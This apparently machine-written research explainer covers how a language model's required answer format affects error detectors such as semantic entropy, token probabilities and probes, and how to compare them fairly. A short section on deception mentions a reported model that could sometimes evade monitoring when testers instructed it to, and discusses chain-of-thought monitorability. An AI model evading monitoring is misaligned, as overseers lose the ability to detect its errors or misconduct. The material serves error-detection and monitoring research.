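# How the Required Answer Format Changes Whether a Language Model's Errors Can Be Detected

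## What error detectors read and what a response format fixes

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes text back. The response format is the form its answer takes: a label, a phrase, a sentence, a JSON object (structured data that other programs can read), or written reasoning followed by an answer. Developers mostly choose the format to suit the person or program receiving the answer, but the choice also matters for error detection. An error detector scores an answer by how likely it is to be wrong, without knowing the right answer. It can use only the model's words, probabilities and internal activity, and the format affects all three.

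### From tokens to an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into next-token probabilities, which add up to 1. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that generates text. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes the next probabilities from the prompt plus everything written so far. It stops at a length limit or at a token that marks the end.

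Sampling temperature controls how random the pick is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely tokens more often, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers compute for each token to produce the logits.

Now take a question that a model gets wrong. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, use "When is the Earth closest to the Sun?", to which their example model answers "during the summer". The right answer is early January, which is winter in the Northern Hemisphere (an Australian could defend the model, but the question takes the north for granted). The same mistake looks like this in five response formats:

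| Response format | The wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Label, with options A spring, B summer, C autumn, D winter | B |
| Phrase | during the summer |
| Sentence | The Earth is closest to the Sun during the summer. |
| JSON object | `{"answer": "during the summer"}` |
| Reasoning followed by an answer | The Earth's orbit is an ellipse, so its distance from the Sun varies. Summer is the hottest season, so the Earth must be closest then. Answer: during the summer. |

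The answers in every row are equally wrong about the astronomy. But the label is a single token with three possible alternatives, while the phrase has many, including "in July" and "in summertime". The JSON object contains punctuation unrelated to the question. In the last row, the model writes two sentences in favour of summer before giving its answer.

### Why a deployed system needs a detector

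Researchers who study error detectors can check responses against known answers. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, mark each response as right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer in a dataset. A deployed system has no reference answer when it responds, but it can act on a confidence score. In the set-up that Xia and colleagues describe, the system returns an answer if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise replaces it with "I do not know". It could also send the doubtful answer to a human reviewer.

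Better models reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. That test set exists only because people noticed the mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than its predecessor Mythos 5, and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Unlike an "I don't know," a confident wrong answer needs a detector, so this change leaves more errors to detect.

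### What each kind of detector reads

**Sampling-based detectors** run the same question through the model several times, at a temperature above zero, and treat disagreement as a sign of error. If ten answers to the Earth question are a mixture of summer, January and "the distance never changes", the detector flags a likely error. If all ten are summer, it flags nothing. Labels such as B are easy to compare because the detector only has to check whether they match. Phrases are harder, because it has to recognize that "in July" and "during the summer" mean much the same thing. Semantic entropy handles this by grouping answers with the same meaning and then computing the entropy over the groups. With written reasoning, no two samples will match word for word, so it makes more sense to compare the final answers. Sampling takes a lot of compute, because every extra sample is another run of the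 model.

**Token-probability detectors** read the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A common version, which Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, use as a baseline, multiplies the probabilities of all n tokens, takes the nth root and subtracts the result from 1:

uncertainty = 1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

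Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model gave "during" a probability of 0.5, "the" 0.98 and "summer" 0.6. The product is 0.294, its cube root is about 0.66, and the uncertainty is about 0.34. Putting the same phrase into a JSON object adds six tokens of punctuation and field name, each with a probability close to 1 because the format requires them. The product is still about 0.294, but the ninth root is about 0.87, so the measured uncertainty drops to 0.13 even though the model's uncertainty about the seasons has not changed. A developer can avoid this by scoring only the tokens inside the quotation marks, but has to know to do so.

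The 0.5 on "during" is also hard to interpret because it may reflect a choice of wording, between "during" and "in", rather than uncertainty about astronomy. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that token probabilities in free text mix variation in phrasing with real uncertainty about meaning. Requiring a label avoids most of this problem.

**Probes** are small classifiers that use a model's hidden states as input. To build one, a researcher collects answers already known to be right or wrong, records the hidden state at a chosen token in each, and trains a classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict which answers are right. For the Earth question, the probe uses the hidden state at a token rather than the word "summer" itself. Which tokens are available depends on the format. The chosen token could be the letter B in one format, and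 the full stop of a sentence or the closing brace of a JSON object in others. A probe trained at one of these positions may not work at another.

**Verbalized confidence**, a fourth signal, is the confidence a model states in words or as a number. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) divides it into numeric reports ("confidence: 0.9") and hedging language ("probably during the summer"). A JSON object can include a field for the number, and a sentence can include the hedge, but the bare label B can include neither.

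A model's stated confidence may not distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, that got an arithmetic problem wrong because it put 30 days in a week. It answered 7800 where the reference was 1820, yet rated its confidence 5 out of 5, the same rating it gave a problem it had solved correctly. A probe on its hidden states scored the wrong answer 0.932 for error and the right one 0.004. These two cases were hand-picked, so they are little evidence of how often a probe outperforms stated confidence. In a much larger comparison, of 80 models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark, Tao and colleagues found that hedging language, scored by a second model, outperformed both stated numbers and token probabilities. Part of that success came from detecting broken formats, because small models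 often ignored the instructions or left out any hedge, the judging model scored such replies as uncertain, and many of them were wrong.

The four signals also require different kinds of access. Sampling and verbalized confidence require only the text of the answers. Token probabilities are available only if the provider exposes them, and probes require access to the model's internals. This is a large part of why most experiments on formats and detection use open models, with roughly 0.35 to 80 billion parameters. Researchers can often make only an educated guess about whether the results hold for frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

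No single signal works best for every kind of error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-ask a question the model got wrong, changing the wording and settings. If some version of the Earth question gets "January", the model could reach the right answer, and they label the error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they label it a confabulation. Signals based on meaning, such as disagreement between samples, worked best on semantic illusions, and signals from inside the model worked best on confabulations. Stated confidence worked best on a third group, wrong answers in which the model had openly expressed uncertainty. In their tests on two models, detection methods also flagged this third group more often than the confident errors. This makes the methods somewhat less useful, because a reader would have doubted the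 hedged answers anyway.

### Scoring the detector

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Suppose two wrong answers have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Matching each wrong answer with each right one makes six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three right answers' scores, while the 0.4 is higher than 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a correct pair. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it.

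Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence, stated or measured, and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Tao and colleagues compute ECE by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin.

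A detector can easily do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.6 to all five answers above. Three of the five are right, so the calibration error is zero. But all six pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the detector is useless for picking out the wrong answers. If it instead assigns 0.99 to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but the average confidence is 0.986 and the accuracy is only 0.6, for a calibration error of about 0.39. Tao and colleagues found that, in practice, good calibration did not reliably bring good ranking of errors. Good ranking is what a team needs if it sends its most suspect answers to a reviewer, but a team with a fixed rule, such as "abstain below 80%", also needs the confidence scores to match the actual accuracy.

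### Silent errors and visible failures

Some wrong outputs can be caught without a detector of this sort. If the model leaves the closing brace off its JSON object, the failure is visible because the receiving program cannot read the object, and the program can ask again. The well-formed object with "during the summer" in it is a silent error, meaning a wrong answer that is well formed and gives the receiving program no sign that it is wrong. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required grammar, can prevent the missing brace but does not stop the model from giving the wrong answer.

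Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, base their evaluation on this difference. They trained two small models to turn people's pizza orders into structured data, and classified the result for each test order as correct, silently wrong, unparseable, or refused. The program that receives the output can detect the last two on its own. *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (2026), which describes a web page running one of these models, gives an example of a silent error. A customer ordered two pizzas, and the model produced a well-formed ticket for one pizza with "small" as a topping.

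### Mistakes and deliberate misbehavior

All the errors so far are honest mistakes, in that nothing suggests the model had the right answer and withheld it. A good deal of research on monitoring AI systems is about deception instead. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves "lying" for cases in which a model can give the true answer but has an incentive to say something false, for instance because its instructions are to sell a product at any cost. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tells its graders not to count an ordinary factual or reasoning error as deception. Even a contradiction between a model's reasoning and its answer is not enough if a formatting error or a mix-up of option labels could explain it, so an awkward answer format can make a mistake look like deception.

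Developers also distinguish factual errors from deception. OpenAI's system card for Astra, for example, reports factual errors and deceptive interactions with users under separate headings. The distinction matters for detection because a method for catching mistakes can assume that the model isn't trying to hide them. That assumption is not safe for deception, since OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers instructed it to.

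One idea from that other literature is also useful for error detection. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. The property can be misbehavior or something harmless. In error detection, monitorability is how accurately an observer can predict whether the answer is wrong from what the observer can see. OpenAI stresses that this depends on the system under observation as much as on the monitor. Changing what the model shows can therefore improve monitorability without changing the detector, and the response format is one of the easiest things to change.

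The pizza experiment suggests that such a change can be worth having. On one of the two models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, Ahmed and colleagues compared the dataset's own bracketed notation with the same orders in ordinary words. The model got 85.8% of orders exactly right with brackets and 87.5% with words, a difference they could not distinguish from noise. Silent errors fell from 10.3% of orders with brackets to 4.5% with words, which on 1,357 test orders means about 61 wrong pizzas instead of 140. Most of that drop corresponds to a rise in unparseable outputs, from 0.6% to 4.6%, which require the customer to repeat the order but don't produce a wrong meal. Both models in the experiment have under a billion parameters and do a single narrow task, so the figures should not be applied to a frontier model, but one can still ask whether, when two formats serve its users equally well, one leaves fewer errors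 unnoticed.

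## How to compare detectors across formats without being misled

Suppose a team asks a model the same questions in two formats, runs the same detector on both sets of answers, and gets an AUROC of 0.65 with labels and 0.80 with full sentences. Switching from labels to sentences changes how often the model is right, which questions it gets wrong, how the grader marks the answers, and the scores the detector computes. Any of these changes can produce such a gap even if the detector works equally well in both formats, so the gap alone doesn't show that sentences make errors easier to detect.

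### Lucky guesses

By guessing, a model will pick the right label out of four a quarter of the time, but it will almost never write the right phrase. Lucky guesses limit what any detector can do with labels, because the model is just as uncertain when it guesses right as when it guesses wrong, so the two look the same.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, a study mainly of what reasoning does to a model's errors, works out this limit, the guessing ceiling. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance rate, which is 1/4 for four options. Suppose the model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. Then

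a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c).

Of the right answers, a share K/a comes from knowledge and a share (1 − K)c/a from luck. At best, a detector scores every wrong answer as more suspect than every known one, so it gets all of those pairs in the correct order. Between a wrong answer and a lucky guess, it can do no better than a coin toss. So

ceiling = K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a).

Althoubi's clearest case is Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Its accuracy was 0.386, so K = 0.136/0.75 = 0.181. Out of 1,000 such questions, the model would answer 181 from knowledge and guess on the other 819, getting about 205 of those right. More than half of its right answers are luck, and the ceiling is 0.470 + 0.265, or about 0.735. A detector that measured agreement among eight sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.605.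 This is still weak, but it is 45% of the way from chance to the ceiling, compared with only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect.

The ceiling rises as guessing matters less. The same model scored 73.3% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, with a ceiling of 0.980. For free phrases, c is close to zero and the ceiling close to 1. So if a developer moved a weak model from phrases to four labels, a flawless detector's AUROC could drop from about 1 to 0.735.

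The formula is better treated as an estimate than as a hard limit. Althoubi checked 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the agreement detector stayed at least 0.094 below the ceiling in all of them. However, the derivation assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge would only lower the ceiling, but misconceptions raise it. A model that has learned that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer picks that option every time, so it never gets the question right by chance. Suppose a hypothetical model knows 30% of the answers, has misconceptions about 40% and guesses on 30%. Its accuracy is 37.5%, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.72. But 80% of its right answers come from knowledge, so a good detector could reach at least 0.90.

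### Different errors in each format

With answer options, a model can also calculate wrongly and still choose the right answer. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 670 atmospheric-science problems in two formats. Models either chose one of four options or wrote a program to compute the answer, which was marked correct if it fell within 5% of the reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% with programs, while GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% and 49.6%. Even after Ran and colleagues corrected for lucky guesses and widened the tolerance to 20%, the gap was 20 to 39 points across six models. Removing problems with faulty answer keys reduced it to 12 to 27 points. Some models may also have struggled to write a working program, but for those that could code,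 programs and written-out answers scored within about 3 points of each other on a related set of problems.

The responses show that much of the gap arises because, on problems where the program's answer was far off, the model often reached the same wrong value when given options and then picked the nearest one. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its value was not among the options. Ran and colleagues did not test error detectors, but this behavior would distort such a test. If a probe flagged the bad calculation, the flag would count as a correct detection in the open format but as a false alarm with options whenever the nearest option was the right answer.

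Asking for JSON can change the answer too. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to requests such as "Name a tree" in prose and in JSON, without constrained decoding. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of 31 categories and changed in the three where the most common prose answer was least dominant. These requests have no wrong answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about errors, but it suggests that format matters most when a model has no strong preference.

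AUROC depends on the mix of questions and on which ones the model misses. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) describes an example with two questions and ten responses to each. The model gets the easy question right nine times, and all ten responses have a certainty score of 1. It gets the hard question right once, and all ten responses have a score of 0. Pooling the twenty responses gives an AUROC of 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5. The score separates easy questions from hard ones but doesn't distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question. A format that widened the gap between easy and hard questions could therefore raise the pooled AUROC of a detector like this.

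Different ways of correcting for difficulty can give very different results. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, found this when comparing languages rather than formats. Seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters answered the same multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The gap almost disappeared when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy was as low as accuracy in the African languages. Most of the gap remained when Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty, measured by how often other models missed the English version. Neither correction is conclusive, because the first compares hard English questions with all the African-language questions, and under the second the models are still less accurate in the African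 languages. Grimbly recommends reporting an adjusted gap alongside the raw one and explaining the adjustment, which is also good advice for comparing formats.

### Graders that favor a format

The simplest grading mistake is to look for the answer in the wrong place. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice science questions collapsed when the prompt asked for chain of thought. The grader took the first character of each response as the chosen letter, but the responses now began with words such as "The" and "Looking". When a better grader searched the same stored responses for a standalone letter, the five models scored 47% to 71%, a much smaller drop from the 73% to 89% they scored without chain of thought.

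Free text causes subtler problems. Many studies grade it with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the response and the reference answer, even if other words come in between. The usual version also penalizes extra words. If the reference answer to the Earth question is "early January", the phrase "in early January" scores 0.8, but the sentence "The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January" scores 0.33 because eight of its ten words are not in the reference. With a common pass mark of 0.5, the phrase passes and the sentence fails.

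*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested how the choice of grader affects the measured performance of detectors. Four open models of about 7 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, each in one brief sentence. The study scored the answers with eight detection methods and marked them with seven kinds of grader. One detector multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, so every extra token made an answer look more suspect, and its scores had an absolute correlation of 0.9 with answer length. Most graders that compare words or embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) also penalized length, with absolute correlations of 0.4 to 0.7. When the detector and the grader both penalize long answers, the detector's measured performance is inflated because its scores match the grader's mistakes. Answer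 length alone, used as a detector, was competitive under these graders but came last when language models did the grading. Probes learned the bias from their training labels. A probe trained on ROUGE-L labels gave scores that correlated with length at 0.7, while one trained on a language model's labels showed no correlation.

Santilli and colleagues also had four people mark each of 450 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The language-model judge agreed with the people (0.80 to 0.85) almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.83 to 0.86). ROUGE-L with the 0.5 pass mark scored 0.

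The choice of grader can change which detector scores higher. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Mistral-7B answered real questions from Google searches. With ROUGE-L as the grader, a token-probability detector had an AUROC of 0.852 and semantic entropy had 0.836. With a language model as the grader, the token-probability detector had 0.584 and semantic entropy had 0.729.

Random grading errors, those unrelated to the detector's score, are less harmful within a single format. Santilli and colleagues prove that these errors pull every AUROC toward 0.5 but don't change the ranking of detectors, as long as the grader is reasonably accurate. If the grader's verdicts of "right" and of "wrong" are each correct 90% of the time, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. This can distort comparisons across formats. Grading labels by matching produces almost no errors, while grading sentences produces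 some, so a detector that works equally well on both could score 0.80 on labels and 0.74 on sentences.

The problem also affects tests of frontier models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that changing the same items from multiple choice to open-ended shifted results on several benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points, in both directions. Software extracted the multiple-choice letters, while a language model judged the open-ended answers, so Gringras attributes the gap to the whole measuring procedure and not to the models' behavior alone.

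### Answer length as a real signal

A long response can be a real sign of error rather than an artifact, because models tend to write more on hard math problems. Althoubi graded by exact match, which removes most of the bias that Santilli and colleagues describe, and still found that length predicted correctness on open-ended competition math with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965. On multiple-choice questions, the range was 0.521 to 0.798.

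Althoubi attributes the difference to answer format, arguing that length is informative only where it varies a lot. That may well be right, but the comparison uses different questions for each format. The open-ended problems are all competition math, while the multiple-choice ones cover science and other subjects, so part of the difference could come from the subject matter.

Response length can also explain why other signals appear to work. For example, longer responses have room for more hedges such as "maybe" and "wait". Counting these hedges in Qwen3-8B's responses gave an AUROC of 0.807 on one set of math problems. When Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

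### The same answer with a different score

A token-probability detector's AUROC can change with the prompt even when the answers and their grades stay the same. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) collected answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, then computed the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons, so it did better than token probabilities computed after the bare question and worse than those computed after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Asking for a short answer was enough to bring token probabilities about level with stated confidence.

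A developer can easily misjudge the effect of JSON by generating answers in that format and later, for convenience, scoring the bare answer after the plain question. The detector may do badly because the prompt changed, but the developer will attribute the poor result to JSON.

### A crossed test

A fair comparison has to handle all of these problems. It can go in this order:

1. Use one model and one set of questions for every format. Questions with short factual answers work well, because they suit every format. Check the answer key first. Ran and colleagues found faults in 19 of the 67 templates behind their problems, and removing them raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points with programs but only 2 to 6 with options.

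2. Run every detector on every format. Give sampling-based detectors the same number of samples each time, and read token probabilities after the prompt that produced the answer. Train a separate probe for each format, then try each probe on the others as well. With only one detector, it's impossible to say whether a format hides errors or merely suits that detector badly.

3. Put all answers into the same form before grading them. Replace the letter B with "during the summer", take the value out of the JSON object, and drop any reasoning before the final answer. One grader can then compare meanings without seeing the format. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, do something similar by having a language model sort free-text answers into groups by meaning and marking each group right or wrong. People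 should still check a sample from each format, in case the judge makes more mistakes on some than on others.

4. Report the answer rate, meaning the share of responses from which the grader could extract a usable answer. On GPQA-Diamond, about 7% of Gemma-3-12B's responses gave a computed value instead of an option letter. Althoubi's accuracy of 0.386 leaves out the unusable responses. Counting them as wrong gives 0.359 and lowers the guessing ceiling from 0.735 to 0.70.

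5. Repeat the comparison on questions that the model missed in both formats. To get an AUROC, set these wrong answers against right answers from questions that it got right in both. The two formats then share exactly the same questions and grades. This can shrink the sample a lot. When Althoubi compared an 8-billion-parameter model's errors with and without reasoning on 500 math problems, 25 problems qualified with reasoning and 117 without, but only 21 qualified in both. The full comparison still belongs in the results, because the restricted one leaves out the errors that a format adds or removes.

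6. Include a detector that uses nothing but the length of the response. If a more elaborate detector can't beat it in a given format, there is no evidence that the elaborate one has picked up anything else.

7. Put an interval around the difference between formats with a paired bootstrap. Draw questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, and keep each question's answers in all formats together. Compute both AUROCs and their difference, repeat this 1,000 times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, uses this method to compare AUROCs and fixes 0.05 in advance as the smallest gap worth calling meaningful. The draws should be of questions and not of single responses, since ten responses to one question are not ten independent pieces of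 evidence.

8. Compare the formats at a fixed rate of false alarms, meaning right answers that the detector flags. On a separate set of questions, choose a threshold for each format that flags, say, 5% of the right answers. Then report how many wrong answers the detector catches and how many get through.

Counting the errors a detector misses can reverse a conclusion based on its detection rate alone. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right when it answers in sentences but only 800 right in JSON. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the detector catches 50% of the errors in sentences and 60% of those in JSON. It works better on JSON, but it misses 80 errors there, compared with 50 in sentences.

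Reporting results at a fixed operating point also shows how little a detector with a weak AUROC helps in practice. Grimbly calculated what share of African-language questions the models could answer if they abstained on the least certain ones until their error rate was no higher than in English. When certainty was measured by token probabilities, they could answer only 7.6%, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

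No published study seems to have crossed labels, sentences, JSON and chain of thought with all three families of detector (sampling-based, token-probability and probes). *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) covers one format change, and reports that showing a 3-billion-parameter Llama model examples of short answers did not improve sampling-based detectors on two sets of open questions. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares probes with uncertainty-based methods on long and short answers, using models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probes did better on both, but the uncertainty-based methods were stronger on short answers than on long ones. Format may not explain that difference, because the long and short answers came from different questions.

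## Detecting errors by sampling several answers

The response format affects a sampling-based detector by limiting how many different answers the model can give and by determining how hard it is to tell whether two answers agree.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known detector of this kind is semantic entropy. As *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) recounts, Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The calculation has three steps:

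1. Ask the question k times at a temperature above zero. Most of the studies below use 5 to 15 samples.

2. Put answers that mean the same into one group. A separate, smaller model reads two answers and predicts whether the first entails the second (if the first is true, the second must be too), contradicts it, or does neither. Two answers match if each entails the other.

3. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of the answers in each group. Then

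semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If all the answers fall into one group, the entropy is 0. If ten samples give ten different answers, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. A label with four options allows at most four groups, so its entropy can't exceed ln 4, about 1.39, however many samples the detector draws.

Researchers have since proposed many variants, but the gains are small. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* compares eleven sampling-based detectors on open questions, using five samples and four models. The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 0.756 to 0.783, with semantic entropy at 0.761. The four best also use an entailment model, but they measure degrees of agreement instead of sorting answers into strict groups. Comparing the answers' embeddings takes less computation but can miss a one-word difference in meaning,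 since "early January" and "early July" may look similar. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) is one attempt to group short answers this way.

### Ten samples in three formats

In an invented example, a model doesn't know the answer to the earlier question, "When is the Earth closest to the Sun?" In ten samples, it writes "during the summer" four times, "in July" twice, "in early January" twice, "in March" once and "the distance never changes" once.

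If the model has to pick a letter instead, summer and July both become B, January becomes D (winter), and March becomes A (spring). No option fits the last answer, so suppose the model picks B there too. If it has to write sentences, it may add details. Suppose two of the "summer" sentences each add a different explanation and one of the "January" sentences adds a distance.

| Response format | Groups, if matching answers must entail each other | Entropy |
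|---|---|---|
| Label | B 7, D 2, A 1 | 0.80 |
| Phrase | summer 4, July 2, January 2, March 1, no change 1 | 1.47 |
| Sentence | two groups of 2 and six single answers | 2.03 |

The model's uncertainty about the astronomy is the same in every row. The label format hides a real disagreement, because "the distance never changes" is now counted as summer. The phrase format adds a doubtful disagreement between "summer" and "July", which go into different groups because July implies summer (in the north) but summer doesn't imply July. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule that groups two answers if neither contradicts the other. That rule would merge summer with July and lower the entropy to 1.09. In the sentence format, the added details split answers that agree about the season.

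Higher entropy helps a detector only if entropy rises more for wrong answers than for right ones. A model could give the correct answer, January, in all ten sentences but add a different distance in each. Its entropy would be 2.30, higher than that of the model that was guessing.

### How labels can hide errors

Suppose a model gives the wrong letter B a probability of 0.85. The chance that every sample is B is about 20% with ten samples (0.85¹⁰) and 44% with five. When every sample is B, the entropy is zero and the detector misses the error. Lowering the temperature makes this more likely. If the other 0.15 all belongs to one letter, going from a temperature of 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of B to 0.97, and the chance that all ten samples are B rises to about 74%.

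The same thing can happen with phrases if the model strongly prefers a wrong one. But labels can also make different errors produce the same answer. Ran and colleagues found that models whose calculation matched none of the options often picked the nearest one. Suppose a model makes five different calculation errors, each with a probability of 0.17, and B is the nearest option to all five results. The probability of B is again 0.85, so ten samples will all be B fairly often. If the model has to write out the number, the chance that all ten samples give the same wrong value is about one in ten million.

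Sampled answers can also agree because of an option's position rather than its content. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, had GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 answer 48 graduate-level science questions 50 times each, with the options in their original order and in two random orders. When the options were shuffled, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.46 to 0.39 for GPT-4.1, though shuffling should make no difference to a model that chooses by content. These drops are only suggestive, because the sample is small and the confidence intervals overlap, but other results also suggest that position affected the answers. The majority answer kept the same content across the orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever option was in that position.

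Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found no such effect. Ku gave eight models 1,037 five-option questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, in the original order and shuffled. Every model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, even for two small models that were right only about 60% of the time, so low ability alone doesn't explain Ding's result. A likelier explanation is that all of Ku's models reason at length before they answer, while the GPT-4.1 models are not reasoning models.

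A developer can guard against position effects by shuffling the options for every sample and comparing the content of the chosen options instead of their letters. A model that chooses by position will then give different answers across samples, but shuffling can't expose an error that the model repeats in every order. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested each question in four option orders. When a model's majority answer changed with the order, the model was right about 44% of the time. On some other questions, the model gave the same wrong answer in all four orders, and every confidence signal in the study stayed high, at 0.65 to 0.89.

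### Matching answers that are longer than a label

One clear advantage of labels is that they rule out grouping mistakes. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* groups its multiple-choice answers by letter, without an entailment model.

Cao and colleagues show how much grouping can matter. Their method samples free-text answers, groups them, and presents the groups to the same model as multiple-choice options, along with "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability that the model gives to the letter of its original answer. With Qwen2.5-32B, this score had an AUROC of 0.940 on trivia questions and 0.850 on questions from Google searches. Without grouping, paraphrases competed as separate options, and the AUROC dropped to 0.874 and 0.741. These drops come from removing grouping entirely in one method, and occasional grouping mistakes should reduce the AUROC less. The method also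 shows that a product can answer its users in phrases and still use labels internally to check those answers.

For very short answers, even crude matching may be good enough. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested two compressed 3-billion-parameter models on the same 200 trivia questions, sampling five answers per question from each model. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.69 with one model and 0.89 with the other, while a simple measure of word overlap between the answers scored 0.84 and 0.87. The models got only 12 and 5 questions right, so these figures are very uncertain, but they provide no evidence that using an entailment model was worthwhile.

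Matching answers by meaning may be harder with models that vary their wording more. *A Systematic Evaluation* found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 on trivia questions with Qwen3-30B but only 0.71 with GPT-5-mini. The paper suggests that GPT-5-mini may express the same meaning in more different ways, which would weaken any detector that relies on similarity. If so, matching will remain a problem as models improve.

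Sentences are also harder to check because one sentence can make several claims. "The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, at about 147 million kilometers" makes two. If ten samples agree on the month but not on the distance, the entropy over whole answers is high, and a user may doubt the month as well. One remedy, SelfCheckGPT, measures how strongly the other samples contradict each sentence of the main answer. Other methods break the answers into single facts and score each one separately, so the detector can flag only the distance. This is an advantage over labels, which can't show which part of the model's thinking is uncertain. But the detector has to make many more comparisons, and splitting the answer incorrectly can cause further errors.

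### Errors that every sample repeats

Grouping the answers, however carefully, doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if it means the same as all 15 further samples. In one example, the question is which widely used structural metal is the lightest. The right answer is magnesium, but the model answered "Aluminum" every time. Some blogs make the same mistake.

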